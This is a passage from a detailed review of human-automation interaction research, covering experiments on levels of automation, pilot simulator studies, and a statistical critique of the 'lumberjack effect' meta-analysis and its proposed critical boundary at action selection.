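Batch Processing, a low level of automation, again gave the best overall performance. It had also done best in the box game, together with Action Support. This is the most consistent finding in the series, though both results came from the same researchers using the same general kind of task.

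Awareness was highest at the intermediate levels, as the usual summary would predict. In the 1997 result, by contrast, awareness was as high under Supervisory Control and Full Automation as under Blended Decision Making. Higher awareness did not bring better performance or lower workload, and people and the machine again performed best together at a different level from the one where awareness was highest.

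The second task may explain why the highest levels of automation lost their advantage. In the box game, students under Full Automation could give their spare attention only to the boxes. Participants in the 2004 experiment also had a gauge to watch. They did better on the gauge when the automation ran the main task for more of the time, and Kaber and Endsley attributed this to freed attention. If freed attention goes to the second task, automation will not improve people's understanding of the task they have handed over. This would also fit the earlier finding by Parasuraman and colleagues that people overlook failures of reliable automation mainly when they have other tasks.

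Workload depended on how much of the time the automation was running, and the level of automation had little effect. The two variables also interacted. Batch Processing was the best level overall and running the automation the whole time was the best schedule overall, but Batch Processing did not work best on that schedule. A designer who combines the best level from one study with the best schedule from another therefore may not get the best combination.

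### Pilots and autoflight

Kaber and Endsley had meant their levels to apply to aircraft and telerobots, which a person operates from a distance. They tried the levels on telerobots with a colleague, Onal. Work on cockpits began with a NASA grant.

*Situation Awareness & Levels of Automation* (Kaber, 2000) matched five of the ten levels to the automatic flight systems of the MD-11, a three-engine airliner. Batch Processing corresponded to the modes in which a pilot sets a speed, heading or altitude and the aircraft holds it. Decision Support corresponded to programming a flight plan into the onboard computer. Under Supervisory Control, the aircraft flew itself and the pilot could step in and enter a new plan. Kaber planned to have private pilots fly a simulation of the approach that ended in the 1995 Cali crash, including its late change of runway. He planned a different scenario for airline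 pilots, who would already know how the Cali flight had ended. A version of SAGAT for pilots was ready, with about 45 questions: 20 on perception, 16 on comprehension and 9 on projection.

Simulator studies with pilots followed, and *Effects of Modes of Cockpit Automation on Pilot Performance and Workload* (Gil, Kaber and colleagues, 2012) summarises the earlier ones. Pilots performed better before a critical event, such as a revised approach, with high-level automation, in which the flight management system steers along a programmed route. With low-level automation, they had better awareness and handled the event itself better. In a 2003 study by Wright, Kaber and Endsley, pilots with high-level automation cared less about planning accurately in advance and relied more on the data stored in the system. In a 2009 study by Kaber and others, pilots who were using high-level automation when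 air traffic control changed their runway were more likely to forget critical procedures and make errors in controlling the flight path, though their workload was lower.

These studies with pilots come closest to the tradeoff that Bainbridge described, but they have two limitations. A runway change is an ordinary event that the pilot has to program into a working system, not an automation failure, so a slow response may reflect the effort of reprogramming as much as a poor understanding of the situation. Higher automation also often came with a simpler interface, and Gil and colleagues point out that this may account for some of the lower workload.

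In their own experiment, Gil and colleagues tested thirteen pilots, most with airline experience, and analysed the results of twelve. Each pilot flew nine simulated arrivals at Reno, an airport in a valley with high terrain around it. The first route from air traffic control always ran into a thunderstorm or used too much fuel. Using one of three tools, the pilot had to reject it, plan another and get it into the aircraft's computer before reaching a radio beacon.

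| Tool | What the pilot did | Distance allowed (low / high time pressure) |
|---|---|---|
| Control-display unit (CDU) | Picked waypoints one by one, calculated fuel by hand, typed in the route | 80 / 60 nautical miles |
| Enhanced unit (CDU+) | Chose among several complete routes, checked the fuel, loaded the route | 27 / 20 nautical miles |
| Continuous descent tool (CDA) | Confirmed the route that the tool judged best, then pressed a button | 13 / 10 nautical miles |

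Pilots finished soonest with the continuous descent tool and took longest with the basic unit. They rated their workload lower with each more automated tool. During planning, but not while they were entering the route, their heart rates rose further above resting level with the basic unit than with the continuous descent tool.

Success rates showed the opposite pattern. Under high time pressure, pilots failed to finish in time more often with the continuous descent tool than with either of the others. Gil and colleagues report the most successes with the intermediate tool, the enhanced unit, although they found no statistical difference between it and the basic unit.

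The deadlines make this result close to meaningless as a ranking. Pilots had about six times as far to fly with the basic unit as with the continuous descent tool. A military transport pilot with some experience of the new tool set the deadlines, and Gil and colleagues concede that he probably expected more than newly trained line pilots could manage. The intermediate tool may have done best simply because its deadline was the most generous for the work it required.

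The experiment also did not measure situation awareness directly. Gil and colleagues inferred that pilots had less of it with the basic unit because they took longer and had a heavier workload. But a pilot who works out the fuel by hand is slow partly because the arithmetic and typing take time, and may end up knowing the fuel state better than one who accepts a proposed route. Gil and colleagues acknowledge that performance is a limited guide to awareness and recommend measuring awareness directly.

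The cockpit studies also show that researchers apply the labels loosely. The 2009 study counted the flight management system as high-level automation, while the 2012 study counted programming the same kind of system through its control unit as the lowest level. By the ten-level table's division of functions, a pilot who plans and chooses the route and lets the computer fly it is using Batch Processing, but Kaber matched this arrangement to Decision Support in 2000. Two studies that both favour "low-level" automation may therefore support different cockpit designs.

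### The best level depends on the measure

A person who must be ready to take over should keep carrying out some of the work, even if the computer does most of it. The box game supports this directly, and the cockpit studies are consistent with it. When time is short, having a person and a computer think up options together looks like a poor use of both. The evidence for leaving the final choice to the person is weaker than one might expect, because doing so in the box game added little to output and lowered comprehension.

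That last result may not apply when automation makes a wrong choice, because the automation in the box game failed by stopping altogether. A person who has given up selecting may understand the situation well and still let a bad choice through. In the only study here that tested this, Chen and Pritchett (2001) gave pilots in a simulated emergency a tool that generated a path to the runway. Gil and colleagues report that, under heavy workload and time pressure, pilots at the highest level of automation tended to follow the path even when it was wrong.

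The table lists the levels that did best on each measure.

| Study | Output | Recovery | Awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaber and Endsley, 1997, with the 1999 article: box game | Most boxes: Action Support, Batch Processing. Fewest expired: Rigid System, Automated Decision Making | Levels where the person helps with implementing | Comprehension only: Blended Decision Making, Automated Decision Making, Supervisory Control, Full Automation | Lowest when the computer selects |
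| Kaber and Endsley, 2004: control task plus gauge | Batch Processing | No result | Intermediate levels | Little effect of level |
| Earlier cockpit studies, as summarised by Gil and colleagues | High-level automation, before a change of plan | Low-level automation, in handling the change | Low-level automation | Lowest with high-level automation |
| Gil and colleagues, 2012: replanning an arrival | Fastest: continuous descent tool. Most successes: the other two tools, with longer deadlines | Not tested | Not measured directly | Lowest with the continuous descent tool |

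## What does the meta-analysis behind the "lumberjack effect" show?

The experiments described so far have conflicting results about which level of automation is best, and most are too small to distinguish neighbouring levels. To get a clearer answer, Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. They concluded that a higher degree improves routine performance and lowers workload, but worsens situation awareness and performance after the automation fails. Their evidence for the routine gain is strong. The evidence for the losses comes from nine to eleven studies and depends on lenient significance tests, and the method cannot measure the size of any of the effects.

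### Taller trees

The aviation psychologist Christopher Wickens and his co-authors proposed the name "lumberjack effect" for what researchers already believed. It comes from a line about trees in the forest, "the higher they are, the farther they fall." The tree's height stands for the degree of automation, and the fall for what happens when the automation fails.

In a talk for NASA, *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) built the lumberjack claim on three older ones: automation helps, it sometimes fails, and people often respond badly when it does. The lumberjack claim adds that both the help and the harm grow with the degree of automation. Wickens and Dixon (2007) had found a similar pattern for warning systems, but the variable was the alarm's reliability. Their version is closer to Bainbridge's worry about machines that rarely fail. A very reliable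 alarm can still have a low degree of automation, so evidence for one version does not necessarily support the other.

The lumberjack image fits both a weak claim and a strong one. The weak claim is that people with more automation lose more when it fails because they were getting more help. They may then do as well as people who had less, just as a tall tree falls farther than a short one but both end up on the ground. The strong claim, which is the one that matters to a designer, is that people who had more automation do worse after a failure than people who had less. Onnasch and colleagues tested the strong claim, predicting that performance under failure would decline as the degree of automation rose.

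### How they pooled the experiments

A meta-analysis usually averages effect sizes, which express each study's difference in a common unit. The original experiments rarely reported them, and using only those that did would have meant dropping many studies. Onnasch and colleagues therefore worked with rankings, in four steps:

1. They ranked the conditions of each experiment by degree of automation, with manual control at 0.
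2. They sorted the measures into six outcomes: routine performance and return-to-manual performance on the main task, the same two for any secondary task, subjective workload, and situation awareness.
3. They ranked the conditions on each outcome. Two conditions received different ranks only if the difference between them was statistically significant (p < 0.05). Otherwise they tied.
4. They computed Kendall's tau for each experiment and outcome, averaged the taus for each outcome, and used a t test to check whether the average differed from zero.

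Suppose an experiment compares manual control, an information aid and an autopilot. The autopilot gives significantly better results than the other two, which do not differ significantly from each other. The outcome ranks are then 1.5, 1.5 and 3. Three conditions make three pairs, of which two have the same order in both rankings and one is a tie, so

τ = (2 − 0) / √(3 × 2) = 2/√6 ≈ 0.816.

Tau is 0.816 whether the autopilot cuts errors by three per cent or by ninety, provided the difference is significant. The table gives tau for this result and some others that the same experiment could have produced.

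| Result of the experiment | Tau |
|---|---|
| Each step up in automation does better | 1 |
| Only the autopilot does better | 0.816 |
| Aid and autopilot do equally well, and both beat manual control | 0.816 |
| Aid best, autopilot second, manual control worst | 0.333 |
| Aid best, the other two tied | 0 |
| No significant differences | 0 |

(The formula gives 0/0 for the last row, and Onnasch and colleagues evidently entered such results as 0.)

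In the second and third rows of the table, tau is the same whether the benefit comes from the autopilot specifically or from any automation. The lumberjack claim is about the degree of automation, yet a study in which every automated condition beats manual control by the same margin supports it as strongly as one in which only the autopilot helps.

The last two rows are a problem for research on intermediate levels. Tau measures whether an outcome keeps rising or keeps falling as automation increases, so it can miss a peak in the middle. If the middle condition is best and the extremes tie, tau is 0, as it would be if automation made no difference. In Kaber and Endsley's 2004 experiment, tau for routine performance is +0.60, although performance was best at Batch Processing, one of the least automated levels.

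### A robot arm that hit a table

The neatest results in the pool came from an experiment that Li, Wickens and two colleagues had run at the University of Michigan but not yet published. According to Wickens, participants steered a simplified simulation of NASA's robotic arm past hazards to a target, a hard task because it requires combining three camera views. They worked unaided, with an orange line that marked the correct path, or with an autopilot that followed the line.

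Participants had several hours of practice and then six trials in which the automation worked perfectly. Each step up in automation made the work faster and more accurate. On the seventh trial, everyone got wrong coordinates, including people working by hand. The orange line led into a table, and the hazard warning failed. Li and colleagues counted how often the arm hit the table or entered a forbidden zone. People with the autopilot did worst. The orange line, which had helped in normal trials, did little harm in this one.

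This experiment has a tau of +1 for routine performance and −1 for both workload and awareness. It has no return-to-manual score, presumably because Onnasch and colleagues used that outcome only for complete breakdowns, and here the automation kept running but gave wrong advice. Their definition of awareness includes mistakes such as following wrong advice without noticing, so failures like the one on the seventh trial could be counted as lost awareness instead of poor failure performance.

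The same restriction affects other studies. Onnasch and colleagues cite Sarter and Schroeder's 2001 experiment with airline pilots as an example of the full tradeoff, but they include only a routine score from it in the pooled results. Their figure for performance after failure therefore applies to machines that stop working, not to machines that give bad advice, and bad advice may be the more common problem with systems that recommend decisions.

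### The pooled results

The table shows the averages and p-values that Onnasch and colleagues reported. The last two columns come from recomputing the tests from the taus they list for each experiment, which reproduces all five averages and all five t values.

| Outcome | Studies | Average tau | p as printed (one-tailed) | p, two-tailed | 95% interval for the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 | 0.001 | +0.24 to +0.78 |
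| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 | 0.06 | −0.69 to +0.02 |
| Secondary task, automation working | 8 | +0.29 | 0.042 | 0.08 | −0.05 to +0.63 |
| Subjective workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 | 0.23 | −0.66 to +0.17 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 | 0.10 | −0.66 to +0.07 |

A positive tau means that the outcome rises with the degree of automation, so a negative tau is desirable for workload. Secondary-task performance is another measure of workload, since people whose main task is lighter should do better on a side task. Three studies also measured secondary-task performance after the automation failed, and all three have a tau of 0.

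Every average has the sign the lumberjack claim predicts, but results vary a lot between studies, except in the first row. Twelve of the 16 taus for routine performance are positive, three are 0 and one is negative. For awareness, five taus are negative, four are 0 and two are positive. For workload, six are negative, four are 0 and two are strongly positive, which means that people in those experiments reported more work as automation increased.

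### Lenient significance tests

Onnasch and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. This halves the p-value compared with a two-tailed test, which looks in both directions. Their choice is defensible because they had predicted each direction in advance, and Bainbridge's argument and several accidents supported those predictions. But a one-tailed test makes most sense when no one would take the opposite result seriously, and Endsley and Kaber's 1999 article had already reported an opposite result. In that article, awareness improved as the computer took over more, and the result is in the pool with a tau of +0.60.

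With two-tailed tests, only routine performance is significant at the 5% level. The p-value is about 0.06 for return-to-manual performance and about 0.10 for situation awareness. Situation awareness also narrowly misses the 5% threshold with a one-tailed test, since its t value is −1.809 and the critical value is −1.812.

Onnasch and colleagues also give a critical t value for each outcome, which a result must exceed to count as significant. These values are for a one-tailed test at the 10% level, not 5%. For return-to-manual performance they give 1.397, while a one-tailed test at 5% requires 1.860 and a two-tailed test at 5% requires 2.306. The result, 2.176, is significant on both one-tailed tests but not on the two-tailed test.

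The meta-analysis reports a p-value of 0.056 for workload, which is wrong. A t value of −1.284 with 12 studies gives a one-tailed p of about 0.11, twice the printed figure, perhaps because someone halved the two-tailed value twice. The t value is also smaller in magnitude than the 1.363 printed as the 10% threshold. The pooled data therefore do not establish that people feel less burdened as automation increases.

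There may also be an error in the other direction. The 1999 article reported lower workload when the computer did the selecting, which it does alone only at the top three of the ten levels. This suggests a negative tau, but the meta-analysis uses +0.80 for that article. The value could be right if workload rose across the seven lower levels, or the sign could be reversed. With −0.80 instead, the average for workload would be −0.38 and the two-tailed p just under 0.05. Because one entry changes the result this much, the conclusion about workload is not secure either way.

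### What the ranks leave out

The average tau was +0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for return-to-manual performance, which means that the experiments showed the gain more consistently than the loss, not that the gain was larger. Tau does not measure the size of either effect, which a designer needs to weigh the routine gain against the expected harm from failure.

Ranks also cannot show the shape of the tradeoff. Onnasch and colleagues point out that if failure performance stayed flat up to a fairly high degree of automation and then dropped, a designer could automate up to that point at no cost. Whether such a point exists is the most useful thing a designer could learn from the data, and they acknowledge that rankings cannot show whether the relationship is a straight line. (They approach the question through a subgroup of six studies, from which they propose the critical boundary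 between analysing information and selecting actions.)

Counting only significant differences also distorts the results, because significance depends on the number of participants as well as the size of the effect. In Cummings and Mitchell's 2007 experiment on supervising several drones, only three people worked at each level of automation. Performance was worse at the high level with p = 0.07, which was coded as a tie, giving a tau of 0. The same difference in a larger experiment would have counted in full. Since many of the experiments had little statistical power, the coding has probably pulled the averages towards zero, and Onnasch and colleagues say that they may have underestimated the trends. This is a fair defence of the weak results, but it doesn't show that the trends are strong, because no one knows which of the zeros are real effects that went undetected.

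The ranking of the conditions is a smaller problem. Onnasch ranked them, and Wickens and Manzey checked the ranking, so the people who judged which conditions had more automation also knew the hypothesis. They state that none of the experiments compared systems whose order is unclear, but three of the 45 possible pairs among Endsley and Kaber's ten levels have no clear order. Reordering those pairs would not change that study's taus by much.

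Jamieson and Skraaning, who run simulator studies of process control, go further in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They say they have "lingering questions" about whether the ranking method can support conclusions about performance, workload or awareness at all, although they used it to add their own results to the table. Their main objection is that few participants were professionals, as 14 of the 18 experiments used students.

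### How much each study counts

Meta-analyses normally give more weight to larger and more precise studies, but this one counts each experiment equally. The only negative tau for routine performance, −0.82, comes from a six-participant drone experiment by Calhoun and colleagues, and it has the same weight as every other result. An experiment with two conditions can only have a tau of −1, 0 or +1, so the designs with the fewest conditions can have the most extreme scores.

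Single studies have the most influence on the return-to-manual result, where each of the nine makes up a ninth of the average. Three have strongly negative taus: −1 for Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), −0.84 for Endsley and Kiris (1995), and −0.82 for Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012). Leaving out any one of these three raises the one-tailed p from 0.03 to about 0.07. For the routine results, even the two-tailed p stays below 0.01 whichever study is left out.

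The coding also does not correct for the advantage of manual control in Endsley and Kiris's experiment, where people working by hand had no automation to lose. Such an advantage makes tau negative even if the degree of automation makes no difference among the people who used it. Other experiments with a manual condition may have the same weakness.

The nine studies are also less independent than a t test assumes. Endsley or Parasuraman co-wrote most of them, and Manzey and Onnasch co-wrote two of the three most negative ones. This is normal in a small field, and nothing suggests that these experiments are worse than others. But researchers who work together tend to use similar tasks and similar automation failures, so a quirk of one laboratory's simulation can affect several results and look like agreement between independent studies.

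The result for awareness depends heavily on the robot arm experiment. Without it, the average shrinks from −0.29 to −0.22 and the one-tailed p rises to about 0.10. The studies also measured awareness in different ways: some used SAGAT or a questionnaire, while others inferred it from mistakes, which risks circularity.

Onnasch and colleagues looked for factors that might explain why some studies showed a stronger tradeoff than others, including the participants' experience, the number of tasks and the quality of the displays. Only the critical boundary made a detectable difference. With so few studies, this is weak evidence that the other factors don't matter. They decline to conclude that good displays do not help, because the test had so little power.

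### Which conclusions survive

The finding that routine performance improves with the degree of automation holds up in every check. It is also the least surprising result, since researchers who design automation experiments usually choose tasks where automation works.

The weaker reading of the lumberjack image, that people with more automation lose more when it stops, is also well supported. Onnasch and colleagues report that eight of the nine studies that measured both routine and return-to-manual performance had a more positive tau for routine performance. The count should be seven of eight, because they have no routine score for Endsley and Kiris. The exception is Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), where both taus are 0. A paired t test on the eight studies gives a two-tailed p below 0.01. But most of this gap could arise without any harm to the person, because the machine's help is gone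 once it stops. In Lorenz and colleagues (2002), both taus are positive. People who had worked with more automation did better while it ran and also recovered better, though less markedly.

The stronger reading, that a higher degree of automation leaves people worse off in absolute terms after a breakdown, is probably right but not firmly established. Five of the nine studies point that way, two have a tau of 0, one has a tau of almost 0, and one points the other way. The true pattern is stronger than the average if the coding hides real effects, as seems likely, but weaker if the comparison with manual control creates some of the negative taus. Onnasch and colleagues wrote that their results "fairly conclusively confirm" the lumberjack hypothesis, but nine studies and a two-tailed p of 0.06 are too little evidence for that claim.

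The claim that lost awareness causes the poor recovery has even less support. The pooled effect on awareness is small and uncertain, and at most five or six studies measured routine performance, recovery and awareness together. Onnasch and colleagues note that the two studies with the largest tradeoff, by Manzey and colleagues and by Kaber, Onal and Endsley (2000), also had large losses of awareness. But the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues had the worst possible tau for recovery and a tau of 0 for awareness. In his 2021 talk, Wickens more cautiously called the effect on awareness "weak (although significant)" and added that the correlation does not imply causality.

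Later accounts of the analysis are often less precise than the original. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues wrote in 2020 that every study in the pool had to measure either performance after a failure or awareness. At least four of the 18 studies, including Sarter and Schroeder's, measured neither. *Cognitive effects of prolonged continuous human-machine interaction*, a review of interfaces that adapt to their users, gives the number of studies as 14 and the finding as an overall negative impact of automation on performance. The analysis found the opposite for routine performance, which is what most people would take "performance" to mean.

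### Evidence since 2014

No one appears to have repeated the meta-analysis with newer experiments and proper effect sizes. Two recent meta-analyses cover related questions. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) pooled studies of cars that steer and control their speed while the driver supervises. It examined drivers' workload, where they look, and whether they take up other activities, so its results bear on how people monitor automation, not on how well they recover when it fails.

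*Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026) combined 265 effect sizes from 87 studies (2000–2024) and found a moderate positive association between situation awareness and task performance. This supports one link in the lumberjack explanation, that people who understand a situation better tend to do better in it. It does not show that more automation lowers awareness, or that awareness at the moment of a failure determines how well people take over.

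The best new evidence on the degree of automation comes from one large experiment, *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025). In it, 204 students worked as air traffic controllers in a simulation, 102 in each of two groups. They all accepted aircraft into their sector, handed them off, and prevented conflicts, in which two aircraft come too close. For one group, the automation highlighted pairs of aircraft at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student had to judge whether they would conflict and, if so, move one of them. For the other group, the automation found and resolved the conflicts.

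The automation missed the same six of 30 conflicts in each group, and students had to notice and resolve these without help. Students with the highlighting resolved them faster than students whose automation normally did the whole job. Both groups lost help they normally had, so the comparison avoids the problem with manual control in the navigation experiment. Each group also had about 100 people, so the result does not depend on a handful of participants.

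The experiment has limits. The students with highlighting were faster partly because they had spent the session resolving conflicts by hand and were in practice, which is an advantage of a lower degree of automation but not necessarily of awareness. Six failures in 90 minutes is also far more than a controller would expect from a system in use. People who have already seen the automation miss something will watch it more closely, so the gap might be wider after a first, unexpected failure. In the coding that Onnasch and colleagues used, the difference in speed would have a tau of −1, and it would have the same tau with a tenth as many students, as long as the result was significant.

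## Is there a best middle level, or a line that should not be crossed?

Endsley responded to the conflicting experiments by advising designers to look for the best arrangement somewhere between manual control and full automation. Onnasch and colleagues replied that every increase in automation does some harm, and that the harm increases sharply once the machine goes beyond analysing information and starts selecting actions, a line they called the critical boundary. Designers could apply this boundary more easily than the advice to automate moderately. But Onnasch and colleagues' main figure for it comes from two experiments that the same three researchers ran in Berlin with one simulation. Only one of the two separated selecting an action from carrying it out, and in that experiment the harm appeared when carrying out the action was automated.

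### Two recommendations

Endsley argued that people understand a situation better when they keep doing part of the work. If so, an intermediate level of automation could deliver most of the benefit and avoid most of the harm.

Onnasch and colleagues doubted such prescriptions because the gains and losses rose together in their pooled results. They saw no level of automation up to which the benefits came without losses. They advised instead that people keep some part in both selecting and carrying out actions if recovery from a breakdown is a serious concern.

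Whether a middle level can be best depends on how the loss from failure grows with the level of automation. A system's net value here is its routine gain minus its expected loss from failure. The example below uses invented numbers and a machine that fails on one shift in twenty.

| The machine | Routine gain | Loss if it grows steadily | Net value | Loss if it jumps at selection | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
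| Does nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Diagnoses | 10 | 100 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Also recommends an action | 20 | 200 | 10 | 300 | 5 |
| Also carries it out | 30 | 300 | 15 | 600 | 0 |

If the loss rises steadily with automation, the most automated system is best. Manual work would be best if failures happened on more than one shift in ten, and a middle level would never be best. If the loss instead jumps at some level, the machine that only diagnoses is best. Arguing for a critical boundary therefore amounts to arguing for one particular middle level, the one just below the boundary. Even with the jump, full automation would be best if the machine failed on only one shift in a hundred, with a net value of 24 against 10 for diagnosis alone.

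### Six studies, two of which count

Onnasch and colleagues looked for the boundary in the six studies that compared automation on both sides of it. In these six, the average tau for routine performance was +0.68, compared with +0.51 in all the studies. For return-to-manual performance, it was −0.90, compared with −0.34.

The −0.90 looks like the most dramatic result in the meta-analysis. However, only two of the six studies have a return-to-manual score: −1 for Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2011), and −0.82 for the experiment that the same three published in 2012. Their average is −0.91, which matches the printed figure apart from rounding. The other four studies contribute nothing to it. (The six routine scores average +0.74, so the printed +0.68 also seems to be slightly off.)

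The two experiments have the same authors, the same simulation, the same kind of participants and nearly the same schedule, so they are closer to one finding repeated than to two independent ones. Two of the authors also co-wrote the meta-analysis. The evidence on recovery is much weaker without these experiments, as the remaining seven studies have an average tau of −0.17, with a one-tailed p of about 0.14.

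The boundary was also found after the fact. It was the only one of several features tried that stood out, and trying several makes it more likely that one will stand out by chance.

The subgroup excludes Endsley and Kaber's 1999 experiment, although the computer takes over selecting an option partway up their list of ten levels. The exclusion is consistent, because none of those levels stops at analysing information. But the experiment is relevant to the same idea, and its tau for recovery was almost 0.

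### Managing faults in a space capsule

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions in a space capsule within limits. When a fault set off the alarm, the student had to work out which of nine malfunctions had occurred and send the right repair order. The repair took a minute, during which the student controlled the affected system by hand. Meanwhile, the student had to log a carbon dioxide reading every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared.

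One group of 14 worked without help. Each of the other three had an aid:

- The diagnosis aid named the fault.
- The recommendation aid also listed the actions to take, which the student then carried out.
- The execution aid also carried out the actions, once the student had confirmed them.

After a day of training, the students worked through five 40-minute blocks with six faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first and last blocks, and the aids were available in the middle three. The aids were always right until the end of the fourth block, when they gave a wrong diagnosis for a seventh fault.

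| Measure | Diagnosis aid | Recommendation aid | Execution aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to the correct repair order, with the aid | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Average time oxygen was out of range, with the aid | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| Students who followed the wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |
| Manual control of oxygen, last block against first | Better | Better | Slightly worse |

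The step from diagnosis to recommendation crosses the critical boundary, but it made almost no difference. The step from recommendation to execution brought the extra benefit in routine operation and also the only decline in recovery, though Manzey and colleagues described the signs of that decline as weak. In the last block, the groups did not differ in how many faults they diagnosed correctly, and all of them identified faults faster than in the first block. The difference in oxygen control was significant (p < 0.05) in a comparison of the execution group with the diagnosis and recommendation groups combined.

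The rank coding does not show where recovery got worse, since tau is −0.82 whether the decline comes only at the first step or only at the second. A result in which recovery declined one step beyond the critical boundary therefore counted in the average as support for the boundary.

Practice explains the result better than choice does. Students with the diagnosis or recommendation aid had to control the capsule by hand during every repair. Over 18 faults, the execution group missed at least 18 minutes of this practice. All three groups kept getting faster at identifying faults, even though an aid had been doing this for them. Manzey and colleagues concluded that the execution aid had held back the skill of stabilising the system. The last block followed a short break, so no one had to take over a fault already under way. The experiment tested whether people could still do the job by hand,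 which is only part of what happens when automation fails during an emergency.

### After a night without sleep

Reichenbach and colleagues used the same simulation to study how decision aids work for tired people. Thirty-two engineering students each did one session during the day and another between 4 and 8 in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. Half had the diagnosis aid and half the execution aid. No group had a recommendation aid, so the comparison spans both the critical boundary and the step after it, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of losing the choice from the effect of losing the manual work.

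While the execution aid was running, students using it identified faults as quickly at night as during the day. Once it was gone, they had considerably more trouble at night than during the day, but students who had used the diagnosis aid did not. Reichenbach and colleagues concluded that a highly automated aid seems to worsen the effects of fatigue when a person has to return to manual work.

That claim is narrower than a tau of −1 suggests, because the problem they described concerns tired operators. The statistical support is also thin. It comes from an interaction between session, block and aid, with p = 0.05 for the time to identify a fault and p < 0.09 for oxygen control. The interaction covers all five blocks and partly reflects how slowly the diagnosis group started at night when its aid first became available. The article gives no separate test for the last block. Neither p-value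 is clearly below the 0.05 threshold that the meta-analysis used to rank conditions.

### The generation effect

To explain the boundary, Onnasch and colleagues drew on the generation effect, a finding from memory research. In experiments by Slamecka and Graf (1978), people remembered the second word of a pair better when they had produced it from a cue than when they had read it. By analogy, an operator who chooses each action should remember more about what was done and why than one who only receives the machine's choices, and so should have a better idea of the system's state when the automation stops. This is a more specific version of the passive-processing account that Endsley and Kiris favoured.

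The theory could be that choosing an action prepares people for automation failure, or that carrying it out does. Onnasch and colleagues emphasised choosing. In his 2021 talk, Wickens said "if you don't act, you can't remember", which would cover carrying out an action that someone else chose. The difference matters for design because a nurse who gives whatever treatment a program recommends is badly prepared for the program's failure if choosing protects people, but fairly well prepared if acting does.

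The capsule experiment counts against the choosing version, since students who carried out recommended actions recovered about as well as those who worked out the actions themselves. This evidence is weak, though, because the groups were small and technical problems removed three of the 14 students in the recommendation group from the analysis of oxygen control. Training had also taught everyone the procedure for each fault, so the diagnosis group was mostly recalling steps rather than working them out.

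The box game is also a problem for the choosing version, because students under Batch Processing chose every target themselves and were still among the slowest to recover. The generation effect concerns memory for particular items, and none of these experiments tested what participants remembered about their earlier actions when the automation stopped.

### When the machine gives bad advice

The case for the boundary is better when the automation keeps running but is wrong, as in two experiments that Manzey and colleagues summarise. In Sarter and Schroeder's study (2001), pilots had to deal with ice forming on the aircraft in flight. One aid told them whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also recommended what to do. With either aid, pilots made better decisions than they did unaided when the aid was right, and worse ones when it was wrong. The difference between right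 and wrong advice was larger with the aid that recommended an action. In Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman's study of military command decisions (2007), wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a specific decision as the best.

These two experiments, from other laboratories, compare information with recommendations more directly than the Berlin experiments do. Neither has a return-to-manual score, so neither is included in the −0.90 figure.

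The wrong diagnosis in the capsule did not produce the same pattern. Between 36 and 50 per cent of the students followed it, with no significant difference between the aids, while 13 of the 14 students without an aid diagnosed that fault correctly. Differences between the tasks may explain this. A pilot who is told only where the ice is must still decide what to do, which gives them another chance to notice that the diagnosis does not fit how the aircraft feels. In the capsule, the diagnosis determined which repair order to send, so a student who believed it had little left to decide. If so, leaving the choice of action to a person protects them only when making that choice requires looking at the evidence again.

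### A robot arm and air traffic control

Onnasch and colleagues had included the then-unpublished robot-arm experiment in their meta-analysis. Li, Wickens and colleagues published the experiment in 2014, the same year as the meta-analysis. It tested 36 participants and included a second kind of automation, which recommended camera views. The results followed the lumberjack pattern, with severe losses when the automation failed.

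Li and colleagues concluded that a medium stage of automation seemed preferable. In the meta-analysis, two of them and their co-authors had just questioned whether medium automation is best. The two statements are compatible if "medium" means the orange guidance line, which supports the person's judgement but does not make the decision. That aid did little harm when it failed, as in the last column of the invented example above.

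The experiment still does not show that selection is the step that matters, because the autopilot both decided how the arm should move and moved it. The air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues, the largest of these comparisons, has the same limitation. Its group with the higher degree of automation lost judging, choosing and doing all at once.

Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found the opposite in an earlier experiment with the capsule simulation. One aid diagnosed the fault and recommended actions, while the other also carried them out unless the operator vetoed them. People recovered better after using the more automated aid, apparently because they had spent more time checking its diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues point out that the fixed interval for a veto gave users of that aid more time to check, and that strong practice effects also make the result hard to interpret.

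| Comparison | What the person gave up | Recovery or handling of the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues: diagnosis against recommendation | Choosing | No clear difference |
| Manzey and colleagues: diagnosis and recommendation against execution | Doing (and, for the diagnosis group, choosing) | Worse control of oxygen |
| Lorenz and colleagues: recommendation against execution with a veto | Doing | Better |
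| Reichenbach and colleagues: diagnosis against execution | Choosing and doing | Worse at night |
| Li and colleagues: guidance line against autopilot | Choosing and doing | Worse |
| Griffiths and colleagues: highlighting against detecting and resolving | Judging, choosing and doing | Slower |

Losses are consistent only in the comparisons where people handed the most over to automation. That pattern fits a line at action selection, but it fits a line at carrying out the action just as well, and it also fits a loss that builds up gradually over several steps. The uncertainty makes little difference to a designer choosing between a system that diagnoses and one that does everything, but it matters a great deal for systems that recommend an action and leave the person to carry it out, which have the least evidence.

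### Does lost awareness explain poor recovery?

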